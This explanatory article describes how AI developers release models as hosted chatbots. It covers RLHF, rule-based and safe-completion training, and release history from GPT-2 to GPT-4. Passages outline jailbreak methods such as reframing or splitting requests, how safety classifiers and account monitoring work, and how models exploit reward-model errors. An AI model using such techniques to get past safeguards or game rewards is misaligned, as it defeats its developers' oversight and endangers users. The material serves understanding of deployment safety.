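# Releasing language models as hosted chatbots after safety work

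## What a chatbot-first release is and how guardrails are made

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to continue or answer whatever a person types. In a chatbot-first release, the developer first offers a new model to the public as a chatbot on its own servers, usually after months of work on what the model will and will not do for people. It may later offer the model through other channels. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Google have released models this way. Other developers publish the model itself for anyone to download. The order of steps has changed over the years, and in 2026 developers often gave vetted organisations access to the strongest models before opening the public chatbot.

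Hosted and open-weights releases differ in who holds the model's weights, or parameters, the numbers that it acquires in training and that determine its answers. In a hosted release, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner runs, and users can only send requests to them. In an open-weights release, anyone can download the weights, run the model and alter it. People use a hosted model through the developer's own chatbot or through other companies' software, which sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface). Guardrails are everything that limits what a released model will do for a user: the refusals it learns in training, filters, usage rules and monitoring.

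### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access. Nobody outside the developer's organisation can use a fully closed model, and sometimes most people inside it can't either. Google's image generator Imagen was fully closed when the company first announced it. Gradual or staged release opens a system in steps over a set period, and the developer uses the time between steps to watch for misuse and study possible harms. Solaiman uses "hosted access" narrowly, to mean an interface on the developer's servers where people can do little more than enter something and read the result, as in ChatGPT. API access also keeps the model on a server, but outside programmers can build on it, examine it more closely and in some cases train it further. A downloadable model leaves the developer's control,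 although the developer may hold back the training data. A fully open model comes with every component. One example is BLOOM, which was built by a research community of more than 1,000 people.

Five of these levels describe what outsiders can access. Staged release is a schedule that can end at any of the more open levels. Solaiman also treats gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with a chatbot, an API or a download. Gating works best on a server, where the developer can revoke access. It is unreliable for downloads because people who receive the weights can pass them on. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion planned to host it first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened.

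Other publications use different categories. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, puts chatbots and APIs into one category of restricted access because the user doesn't possess the model in either case. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release, meaning which parts of a system are available and to whom, from access, which also depends on resources, ease of use and usefulness. The distinction matters because few people own hardware that can run a very large downloadable model, while a free chatbot needs only a browser.

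The phrase "staged release" has changed meaning. In 2019 OpenAI used it for GPT-2, whose weights it published in four sizes over nine months. Most leading models since then have stayed on servers, and the phrase now usually means opening a hosted model step by step, to more users or through less restricted channels, and using each step to find and fix problems. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, describe both a staged release of weights and a gradual release of access. In the first, trusted partners or the public use the model through an API, and the developer publishes the weights once it is confident that the risk to society is minimal. In the second, more users get access over time, but the developer may never publish the weights. One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) still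 envisaged publishing the weights eventually, after releasing research papers and then an API or a test page.

By 2026, a staged release could also make different abilities of one model available at different times. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model would be available soon but that a group of testers would be the first to use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Ordinary customers therefore still lacked access to part of the model when it reached general availability, the point at which any customer, free or paid, can use a model. Programmes that give vetted users a model with some guardrails relaxed are called trusted access. Iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing successive models to the public to learn from their use, is a broader idea than staged release because it covers a series of models rather than one.

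### What the developer still controls

A chatbot consists of more than weights. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, distinguish the model from the system around it, which can include an interface, system instructions, content moderation and records of use. System instructions are standing text that reaches the model ahead of the user's message. OpenAI uses them, for example, to tell GPT-5.5 when to ask for confirmation before a risky action on someone's computer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), this lets the company change the policy quickly when it finds a problem, and lets API customers set a confirmation policy of their own. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's tests, risks and guardrails.)

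Who runs the system decides who can make such changes. The table compares the usual position in the three channels.

| Means of control | Developer's own chatbot | API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Developer writes them | Developer sets limits; customers add their own | Whoever runs the model writes them |
| Further training by users | Usually unavailable | Possible where the developer offers it, on its servers | Anyone with the hardware can do it |
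| Rate limits | Developer caps use per person | Developer caps use per customer | None |
| Identity | Developer can require an account | Developer knows the customer, and end users only if the customer identifies them | Unknown once copies circulate |
| Logging | Developer can record conversations | Developer can record requests, subject to its terms | Developer sees nothing |
| Updates | Developer changes the model for everyone | Developer changes the model for everyone | Users may keep the old version |
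| Withdrawal | Developer can close an account or the service | Developer can cut off a customer or the service | Impossible for copies already out |

A company that uses OpenAI's API to build a homework helper on GPT-5.5 may have thousands of users, but their requests all reach OpenAI under the company's name. OpenAI therefore lets customers attach a safety identifier to each request, linking it to a particular end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole application.

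A developer that releases open weights can still publish a licence that forbids harmful uses, or require people to accept terms before downloading the model. Solaiman notes that such licences are hard to enforce because nobody can fully monitor how people use a downloaded model. Solaiman also notes that downloading makes it easier to weaken or disable content filters. If a developer publishes weights and also runs a chatbot on the same model, its filters and logs cover only the people who use that chatbot.

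### Training the model to answer or refuse

An example request in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows what each guardrail contributes. A user asks for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge reliably from 25 metres away, and for the chance of a misfire. The user could be preparing a fireworks display or building a weapon, and the wording doesn't show which.

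A model that has only learned to predict text has no settled way to handle the question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of such a model responding to "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Developers first correct this by training the model on supervised examples, each of which pairs a request with a good answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the early method. About 40 contractors wrote the answers, and OpenAI trained its existing model GPT-3 on examples for roughly 13,000 requests. Many of the requests came from people trying earlier versions on the API's test page, where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on their data. For the fireworks request, a contractor would write the answer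 the model should give, and training would make similar answers more likely.

Writing answers is slow, and people find it easier to choose between answers than to compose them. The next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. In the InstructGPT work, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each request; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used these, across 33,000 requests, to train a separate reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. The difference between two answers' numbers gives the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. A lead of one point means odds of about 2.7 to 1. The language model then practises on further requests, and training adjusts its weights to raise the reward while keeping it close to where it started:

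$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$x$ is a request from the collection $D$, and $y$ is an answer to it. $\pi$ is the model in training, which assigns a probability to every possible answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the one produced by training on supervised examples. The reward model supplies $r(x,y)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, over requests on the outside and over the model's answers on the inside. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are and equals zero when they agree. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a single answer, the penalty is $\beta$ times the logarithm of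 the ratio of the two probabilities, so an answer that has become ten times as likely as at the start receives a penalty of about $2.3\beta$. Lambert explains that a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves it less free to increase its reward.

Without the penalty, training tends to go wrong because the reward model only approximates what people prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model which maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. For instance, it could settle on a style of answer that scores well but helps nobody.

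RLHF trains a model towards whatever the raters prefer, and its formula contains no term for safety. In the InstructGPT work, the contractors who supplied the training data put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful. OpenAI deferred the difficult decisions about when to refuse. The method achieved its aim. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. But a rater who values helpfulness above all would reward complete specifications for the pyrotechnic charge.

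Asking raters to weigh safety as well creates further problems. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) found in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that vague instructions lead raters to rely on personal judgement, which can make a model overcautious or preachy. In one of their experiments, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not have helped people in other countries. If the safety policy changes later, developers may have to pay for new ratings.

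Their alternative starts from a written policy. It assigns each type of request one of three responses: a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help; a soft refusal, which declines with more care, for instance by acknowledging a distressed user's feelings; or compliance. The researchers broke each ideal response into simple statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A second language model, the grader, reads the answer and returns a probability that each statement is true. These probabilities enter the reward directly:

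$$R_{\mathrm{total}}=R_{\mathrm{rm}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

$R_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness, each $\phi_i$ is a feature derived from the grader's probabilities, and the weights $w_i$ set how much each feature counts. Tuning the grader's instructions took only 518 hand-labelled answers, but the approach did need a capable grader, because the smallest model judged the statements correctly 44 per cent of the time and the largest 94 per cent. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the resulting model scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety ratings and 95.8 for one trained for helpfulness alone. Since the rules and the human ratings produced comparable safety, the model trained on human ratings must have lost points mostly by refusing safe requests.

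Rules of this kind still require someone to decide in advance whether to refuse or answer the fireworks request, and either choice is bad for some of the people who send it. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which learned to make that choice, gave Yuan and colleagues a full answer with numbers. When they reworded the request to sound slightly more like a plan, o3 refused outright.

For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI changed what training rewards. The new method, safe completion, bases the reward more on the answer and less on guesses about the user's intent. In the supervised stage the model learns to answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest something else. In the reinforcement stage each answer receives a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, $h\cdot s$. If a complete set of specifications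 scored 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, its reward would be 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2, while a safe and useful partial answer might receive 0.7. Training therefore favours the partial answer. GPT-5 declined to give the figures, pointed to fire-safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers or a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers.

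This serves the pyrotechnician better than a flat refusal and gives less help to someone with worse intentions, but it depends on the model drawing the line in the same place each time. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test that varies the apparent intent of a request while keeping the task the same, found that models can look safe on average and still change their behaviour after a minor rewording. Training alone cannot guarantee where the line falls, so developers also test the model and add safeguards outside it.

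### Testing and watching the model

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave before others do. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model past its guardrails. A tester might present the fireworks request as a physics exercise, or split it into harmless-looking questions across a long conversation. The most serious finding is a universal jailbreak, which works across a class of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found one when it tested GPT-5.5's cybersecurity guardrails.

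Software now does part of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes attacker models that generate jailbreaks against the company's earlier models. OpenAI uses such attacks in training, then tests the new model partly with attackers not used in training, to see whether it has learned something general or only memorised old tricks. Another test lets an attacker read each reply and adjust its approach. If the attacker gets ten attempts, for example, the model passes only if it withstands all ten. This standard is fair for a public chatbot because an attacker can usually try again.

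Once people are using the model, separate AI systems called safety classifiers examine requests or answers and block or reroute those they judge dangerous. OpenAI uses a two-tier system for cybersecurity on GPT-5.5. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model that can reason about the safety policy decides which type of threat, if any, the answer falls under, and blocks answers in the high-risk types. This saves computing power because most conversations never reach the slower model. If OpenAI applied the same design to explosives, the fast classifier would flag the fireworks request, and the slower model would allow GPT-5's answer about standards and checklists. If a jailbreak got GPT-5 to produce the full specifications, the slower model could still block them before the user saw them.

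The last layer tracks users' behaviour over time. A series of questions about larger charges and avoiding detection is more concerning than a single question about pyrotechnics. When an account passes set risk thresholds, OpenAI's cybersecurity systems escalate it to automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. The company may then monitor the account more closely, restrict it, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI concedes that this approach is imprecise in a field where defenders and attackers do much the same work. It cites this as a reason for widening its trusted-access programme, which checks users' identities before relaxing the guardrails.

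With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began to connect these layers. It trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users whom its systems had flagged as potentially high risk, and added a component that combines warning signs from separate conversations. The same fireworks question could therefore get different answers for different accounts. When someone downloads a model and runs it without these systems, the only protection left is whatever refusals remain in the weights.

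### The reasons for hosting first

Developers most often justify hosted release as a way to control misuse. A host can identify users, limit how much they generate and block them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes providing access to the most capable systems through hosted interfaces or structured agreements, with identity checks, logging and the ability to revoke access, so that someone is accountable for every use.

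Hosting also lets a developer learn from use. The requests used to train InstructGPT came largely from people using models on OpenAI's servers. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took past conversations with the previous model, stripped of identifying details, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and counted how often those replies broke its rules. It also collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. A developer that only publishes weights has no comparable record of what people ask.

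Another reason to host a model first is that the developer can still withdraw it. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that a developer can update or shut down a hosted model with little disruption if problems appear while the user base is small. Once the weights are public, through release or theft, the developer cannot take the model back. Partnership on AI gives the same warning in its advice on open releases.

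Developers also have commercial reasons to host their models. A host can charge by subscription or by the request, whereas any company with enough servers can offer an open-weights model, and the original developer may earn nothing from it. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property, alongside misuse, among the reasons to withhold training details, and OpenAI treats theft of its weights as a loss of intellectual property as well as a danger. Hosting protects a model's weights better than its abilities, because a competitor can still train its own model on the hosted model's answers. This practice, called distillation, can copy much of what the original can do.

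Computing capacity is scarce, and every answer from a hosted model uses some of the developer's. Opening to a few users first, or capping each person's requests, keeps demand within what the servers can handle. This is more a reason to open slowly than a reason to host, since people who download the weights supply their own hardware. Guardrails also use computing capacity. OpenAI reports that monitoring GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour by the model itself takes significant computing power.

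Outsiders can rarely tell which of these reasons is behind a restriction. Solaiman describes rate limits as both a defence against attacks and a way to avoid overloading servers. A waiting list for a new model can serve safety, capacity and publicity at once.

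## GPT-2 and GPT-3, from staged weights to hosted access

OpenAI announced GPT-2, its first staged release, on 14 February 2019, without a chatbot or public hosting. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, although it sometimes lost the thread or described fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam as the misuses the company feared. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the training data. Anyone can now download far more capable models than GPT-2, and by June 2024, training a model of its class from scratch cost about $20, as Willison noted in *GPT-2 five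 years later* (2024).

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risks for months. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who remembered people urging the company to wait until after the US midterm elections of November 2018. Staff also wanted to set a precedent and get the field used to holding some work back, because they expected later models to be more dangerous. In January 2019 Google researchers had described writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use of a related design, and OpenAI wanted to draw attention to the risks before other laboratories released similar models in the usual way.

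### Four sizes in nine months

In its February announcement, OpenAI promised only a further public discussion in six months. In May it described its plan as a staged release. It expected smaller models to be less useful for deception because their text was less coherent, and it could use what it learned from one size to decide about the next. OpenAI released the full model, the last stage, on 5 November (Synced, 2019).

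| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts and a template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and the final report |

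(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how four outside teams studied the models between release stages. Cornell University studied whether readers believed generated news, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied extremist uses. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after GPT-2 had been trained further. The standard agreement barred partners from passing the model on or using it commercially. Partners had to report every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

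So OpenAI chose the researchers whose findings would inform its own decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors would have less reason to fear losing access over unflattering results.

OpenAI tested whether software could tell GPT-2's text from human writing. Each sample was equally likely to be either, so guessing would be right half the time. A simple detector that counted words and pairs of words was right 88 per cent of the time on text from the smallest GPT-2 model and 74 per cent on text from the largest. OpenAI then trained RoBERTa, a language model built for analysing text rather than generating it, on examples of both kinds. This detector was about 95 per cent accurate on text from the largest model.

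The accuracy of detectors for GPT-2's text depended heavily on how the model picked its words. At each step, a model can choose among all possible next words according to their probability, or only among the 40 most likely. A detector trained on text produced with the 40-word limit was about 99 per cent accurate on similar text, but only about 50 per cent accurate on text produced without the limit. A detector trained on text from a third method, which chooses from a shortlist that grows or shrinks with the model's certainty, was 94 to 97 per cent accurate on all three.

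That accuracy was still too low for practical use. In August OpenAI estimated that a working detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. A detector that misjudged 5 per cent of human writing would wrongly flag 50,000 out of a million genuine posts. The company concluded that websites would also need human judgement and other signals, such as how quickly an account produces text.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell, surveyed readers on whether they found GPT-2's news stories credible. In the first survey, a person picked the most readable outputs, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72 per cent of readers judged such stories credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. The second survey used no human editor. OpenAI gave each of the three larger models the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship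 and generated 300 stories per model, and a program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

The average scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model, and the difference between the last two was small enough to be due to chance. Many readers noticed errors and explained them away. Some suspected fake news, but none said they thought a machine had written the story. Everyone in the second survey read a generated story, so its scores can be used to compare the models with one another but not with real journalism.

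OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to publish the larger one. The comparison was reasonable because the 774-million-parameter model was already public. But a developer that always measures each step only against the previous one can greatly increase the total risk through steps that each look minor.

The Middlebury team found a more specific danger in GPT-2's ability to imitate extremist writing. The team trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist texts (white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and generated about 50 texts from each resulting model with the opening "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The generated texts mostly kept to the vocabulary and positions of their sources. An existing detector missed most of them but almost never mislabelled human writing, so even one or two flagged texts in a hundred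 from the same network could justify suspicion.

### Objections and replicas

Many researchers accused OpenAI of hype. GPT-2 beat the previous record on one standard test of word prediction by only 0.8 points, and a researcher joked on Twitter that this gain had made the model dangerous. Shevlane explains that such warnings meet suspicion because a laboratory that calls its model dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough, and many academics already thought industry laboratories took too much credit. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and admitted it was unsure whether the decision was right.

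Others objected on behalf of open science. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019), Hugh Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Zhang argued that society can protect itself from destructive technologies only by restricting access, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them, which is why Photoshop did so little damage. Zhang added that withholding the model would stop other researchers from checking and building on the work, and that OpenAI should commit to a release date if it thought a delay necessary.

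An opposing essay, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that fake media had never been easier to make, and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth. The Cornell surveys give some support to both essays. Readers were easy to fool, as OpenAI feared, but perhaps partly because few of them knew that a machine could write a news story, which Zhang wanted to change.

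Critics also said that outsiders would soon rebuild the model. OpenAI had conceded in February that some could, and hoped only to limit how many did and gain time for discussion. In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model trained on news articles. They did not release the largest version publicly, but they published the training code and gave the weights to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, checked the names of those who asked with a web search. He told Shevlane that the biggest danger was withholding such models, because researchers could not then prepare defences.

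In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He spoke to OpenAI staff by the next day and eventually decided not to publish. His model also turned out to be much weaker than the original. In August, two master's students at Brown University published their own replication. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided, and stressed that the students had no earlier experience with language models. They argued that others could do the same, and that large models were the best available tool for detecting generated text.

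By August 2019, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In its final report, it accepted that secrecy could no longer stop a determined person from replicating the model. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI said it still completed its staged release to give the field a full test case.

Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. It made malicious people wait about four to seven months longer to download a model similar to the full GPT-2, and several research groups chose to hold back their own larger models. It is unknown whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI monitored online forums and found some discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no sign of anyone writing code for it. This is weak evidence about the full model, which hardly anyone outside OpenAI could use for most of the period, and even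 weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals, whose work OpenAI acknowledged it could not easily observe.

### GPT-3 behind an API

OpenAI did not release the weights of the more capable GPT-3 and instead opened an API on 11 June 2020. The API began as a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), and businesses and researchers had to request access.

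OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open weights. Revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organisations apart from big companies could have run such large and expensive models themselves, but smaller businesses could afford to use them through an API. OpenAI could also widen access over time and withdraw it if an application proved harmful. The first reason would have applied to a harmless model too, so the choice of an API does not by itself show how dangerous OpenAI thought GPT-3 was.

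Customers in the beta still needed OpenAI's approval to launch a product. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live, considering who would use it, how it might be misused and how freely users could generate text. It cut off uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing, in which a campaign poses as a grassroots movement. It considered open-ended applications especially risky and discouraged customers from building general chatbots, though it later launched one itself, ChatGPT.

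OpenAI would probably have accepted a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions. Its developer could place each user's question below a few examples, including one in which the chatbot declines a question about a US presidential election. GPT-3 would then tend to follow the pattern and decline questions on other subjects. If the developer later loosened this restriction, OpenAI could in principle notice, because every request passed through its servers.

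More than 300 applications used GPT-3 by March 2021, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. On 18 November 2021, OpenAI ended the waiting list for developers in supported countries after 17 months. OpenAI (2021) attributed this to better safeguards, including models trained to follow instructions, a free content filter and monitoring. It prohibited all adult content because its systems could not reliably separate harmful from acceptable cases. The announcement gave no figures for misuse or for the filter's accuracy, so outsiders could not judge how much safer the service had become.

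Hosting later allowed OpenAI, working with Microsoft, to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2024). This supports the case for monitoring, although a banned user may still turn to another model.

### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) made a general argument for releases like GPT-3's. A trained model is both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. Debates about publication had focused on which information to withhold. Shevlane argues that withholding information cannot separate good uses from bad ones, because someone who knows enough to run a model for one purpose can usually run it for another.

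Shevlane illustrates this with DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers. They worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the final piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Releasing GPT-2 in stages by size was also imprecise, because the smaller models were worse at both useful and harmful tasks. He therefore does not count GPT-2 as structured access.

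Under structured access, people can use the tool without receiving the information they would need to rebuild it. The developer needs controls on use, which it can build into the model or into its procedures. For instance, it could prevent medical diagnosis by turning away customers who want the model for that purpose, without having to remove medical text from the training data. Users could remove the controls on use if they could modify or copy the model, so the developer must also restrict both. Keeping the weights on a server mostly does this, and limiting the number of requests makes distillation harder.

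Under hosted access, researchers can no longer examine the weights directly. Shevlane suggests they could send the developer a program that analyses the model, and the developer could run it and return the results. He also proposes a shared hosting organisation for universities and small laboratories that cannot afford their own servers and reviewers.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in companies that also profit from selling access. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as the law bars shops from selling alcohol to children. He also doubts that open weights spread power evenly. A person who downloads a model can use it freely but has no say over how others use it, and some tools mainly help those who already have authority. An employee, for example, cannot put the boss under AI surveillance just because the software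 is free. Although outside bodies could set the rules for hosted models, OpenAI wrote the rules for GPT-3 itself, judged the applications and collected the revenue.

Companies that sold access to language models soon tried to agree on common practices. On 2 June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs published joint recommendations. *Best practices for deploying language models* advised providers to prohibit harmful uses such as fraud and spam, and to enforce the ban with rate limits, filters, monitoring and approval of applications. It also advised them to test their models, reduce unsafe behaviour through methods such as learning from human feedback, and publish known weaknesses and lessons about misuse. It recommended that people who review model outputs have good working conditions and the right to decline a task.

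Anthropic, Google and Microsoft issued statements supporting the recommendations, which were voluntary and preliminary and set no test that a model had to pass before release. The three companies hoped that developers of open models would use them too, although rate limits and monitoring suit only hosted models. Percy Liang, director of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, welcomed the effort but wanted more people to help write the rules, because he thought the legitimacy of the process mattered as well as the result.

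## ChatGPT, Bing and the six months before GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general chatbot, on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" with no waiting list. Almost six months earlier, it had joined Cohere and AI21 Labs in recommending careful release practices.

The technology behind ChatGPT was not new. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year before ChatGPT's release. They belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, an update of GPT-3. OpenAI released only the version trained for conversation as a chatbot first, and had added it to the API by early March 2023.

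### Why a chat window

In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) said that dialogue allowed the model to answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and reject inappropriate requests. It gave the example of a user asking about Christopher Columbus's supposed arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT, the earlier model, described a happy visit. ChatGPT replied that Columbus died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT much as it trained InstructGPT, but added conversations in which people played both the user and the assistant. John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard tests barely differed from those of its predecessors, but that it was easier to use.

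OpenAI also wanted feedback from users. They could report bad answers and content filter mistakes in the chat window, and the company offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for useful reports. It was most interested in harm that could arise in ordinary use, when nobody was trying to provoke it. Testers inside a company have trouble finding such cases because they don't know what millions of people will ask.

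Competition influenced the timing. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, reported that OpenAI's staff had spent the year preparing GPT-4 and planned to release it in early 2023, along with a few chatbots for trying it out. In mid-November an executive told them to release a chatbot built on an older model within two weeks. Some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and thought that feedback on the old model would improve the new one. Roose relied on anonymous sources, and OpenAI declined to comment. A Forbes article that Willison (2025) quoted also reported that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields, and returned to it in November after those tools failed to catch on with its own staff.

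Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to succeed. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had withdrawn another model, Galactica, after three days. The one hint of success came from a small early test group. The Verge (2024) reported that about a tenth of the group used the chatbot every day, and that two testers talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Willison (2023) quoted an account in The Atlantic of a staff betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but the service passed a million users within five days. The launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice it.

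Two months later ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day, according to Roose's sources. A figure of 100 million users also circulated. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, a short commentary on Roose's article, Willison thought the 30 million figure more reliable because the other came from a company that estimates web traffic from browser extensions. The service often ran out of processing power and went down. Each conversation cost OpenAI a few cents, which probably added up to millions of dollars a week. In early February the company announced ChatGPT Plus, a $20 monthly subscription. Google declared a "code red" and sped up its own AI products.

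### Checks before the launch and lessons after it

OpenAI prepared ChatGPT much as it had prepared earlier models. Staff met to try to break it, outside groups also tried, and trusted users got early access. Schulman told Heaven that the main worry was invented facts. The company's tests, which he called limited, suggested that ChatGPT was somewhat more factual and safer than the models already available, and OpenAI considered this sufficient. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that the unwanted answers testers found were all of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced.

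OpenAI had used similar reasoning in 2019, when it released a larger version of GPT-2 partly because its output seemed little more persuasive than that of the version already public. For ChatGPT, the comparison covered what the model could write but not how many people would use it. An error that a few thousand programmers can work around matters more when tens of millions of people, many of them new to language models, might rely on the answer. Agarwal later acknowledged that problems the company already knew about had become critical because of ChatGPT's popularity.

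After the launch, the team collected the worst examples users had found, such as code for stealing credit card numbers, and discussed how to fix them. Many came from jailbreaks. OpenAI added these to its training and test data, and also had one chatbot attack another so that it could train ChatGPT on the attacks that worked. Agarwal said the jailbreaks hadn't surprised the team. Schulman had underestimated how much people would care about the chatbot's politics, and thought better choices in collecting training data could have reduced the problem. Users therefore helped OpenAI decide which problems to fix first and supplied examples for fixing them, but the interviews describe few kinds of failure that the company had not foreseen.

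### Testing GPT-4

GPT-4 already existed when ChatGPT came out. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says that the model finished training in August 2022. This must refer to the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict text, because OpenAI continued to train its behaviour until shortly before the release on 14 March 2023. The card distinguishes GPT-4-early, a version trained to follow instructions but with few safety measures, from GPT-4-launch, the version released to the public.

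In August OpenAI began to recruit outside experts for red-teaming, and eventually more than 50 took part. Their fields included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI chose the areas that seemed riskiest, and the experts tested them in rounds, with the company changing the model between rounds. Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, interviewed more than a dozen of the experts. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. For 50 people, that comes to between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, or at most about one person's working year.

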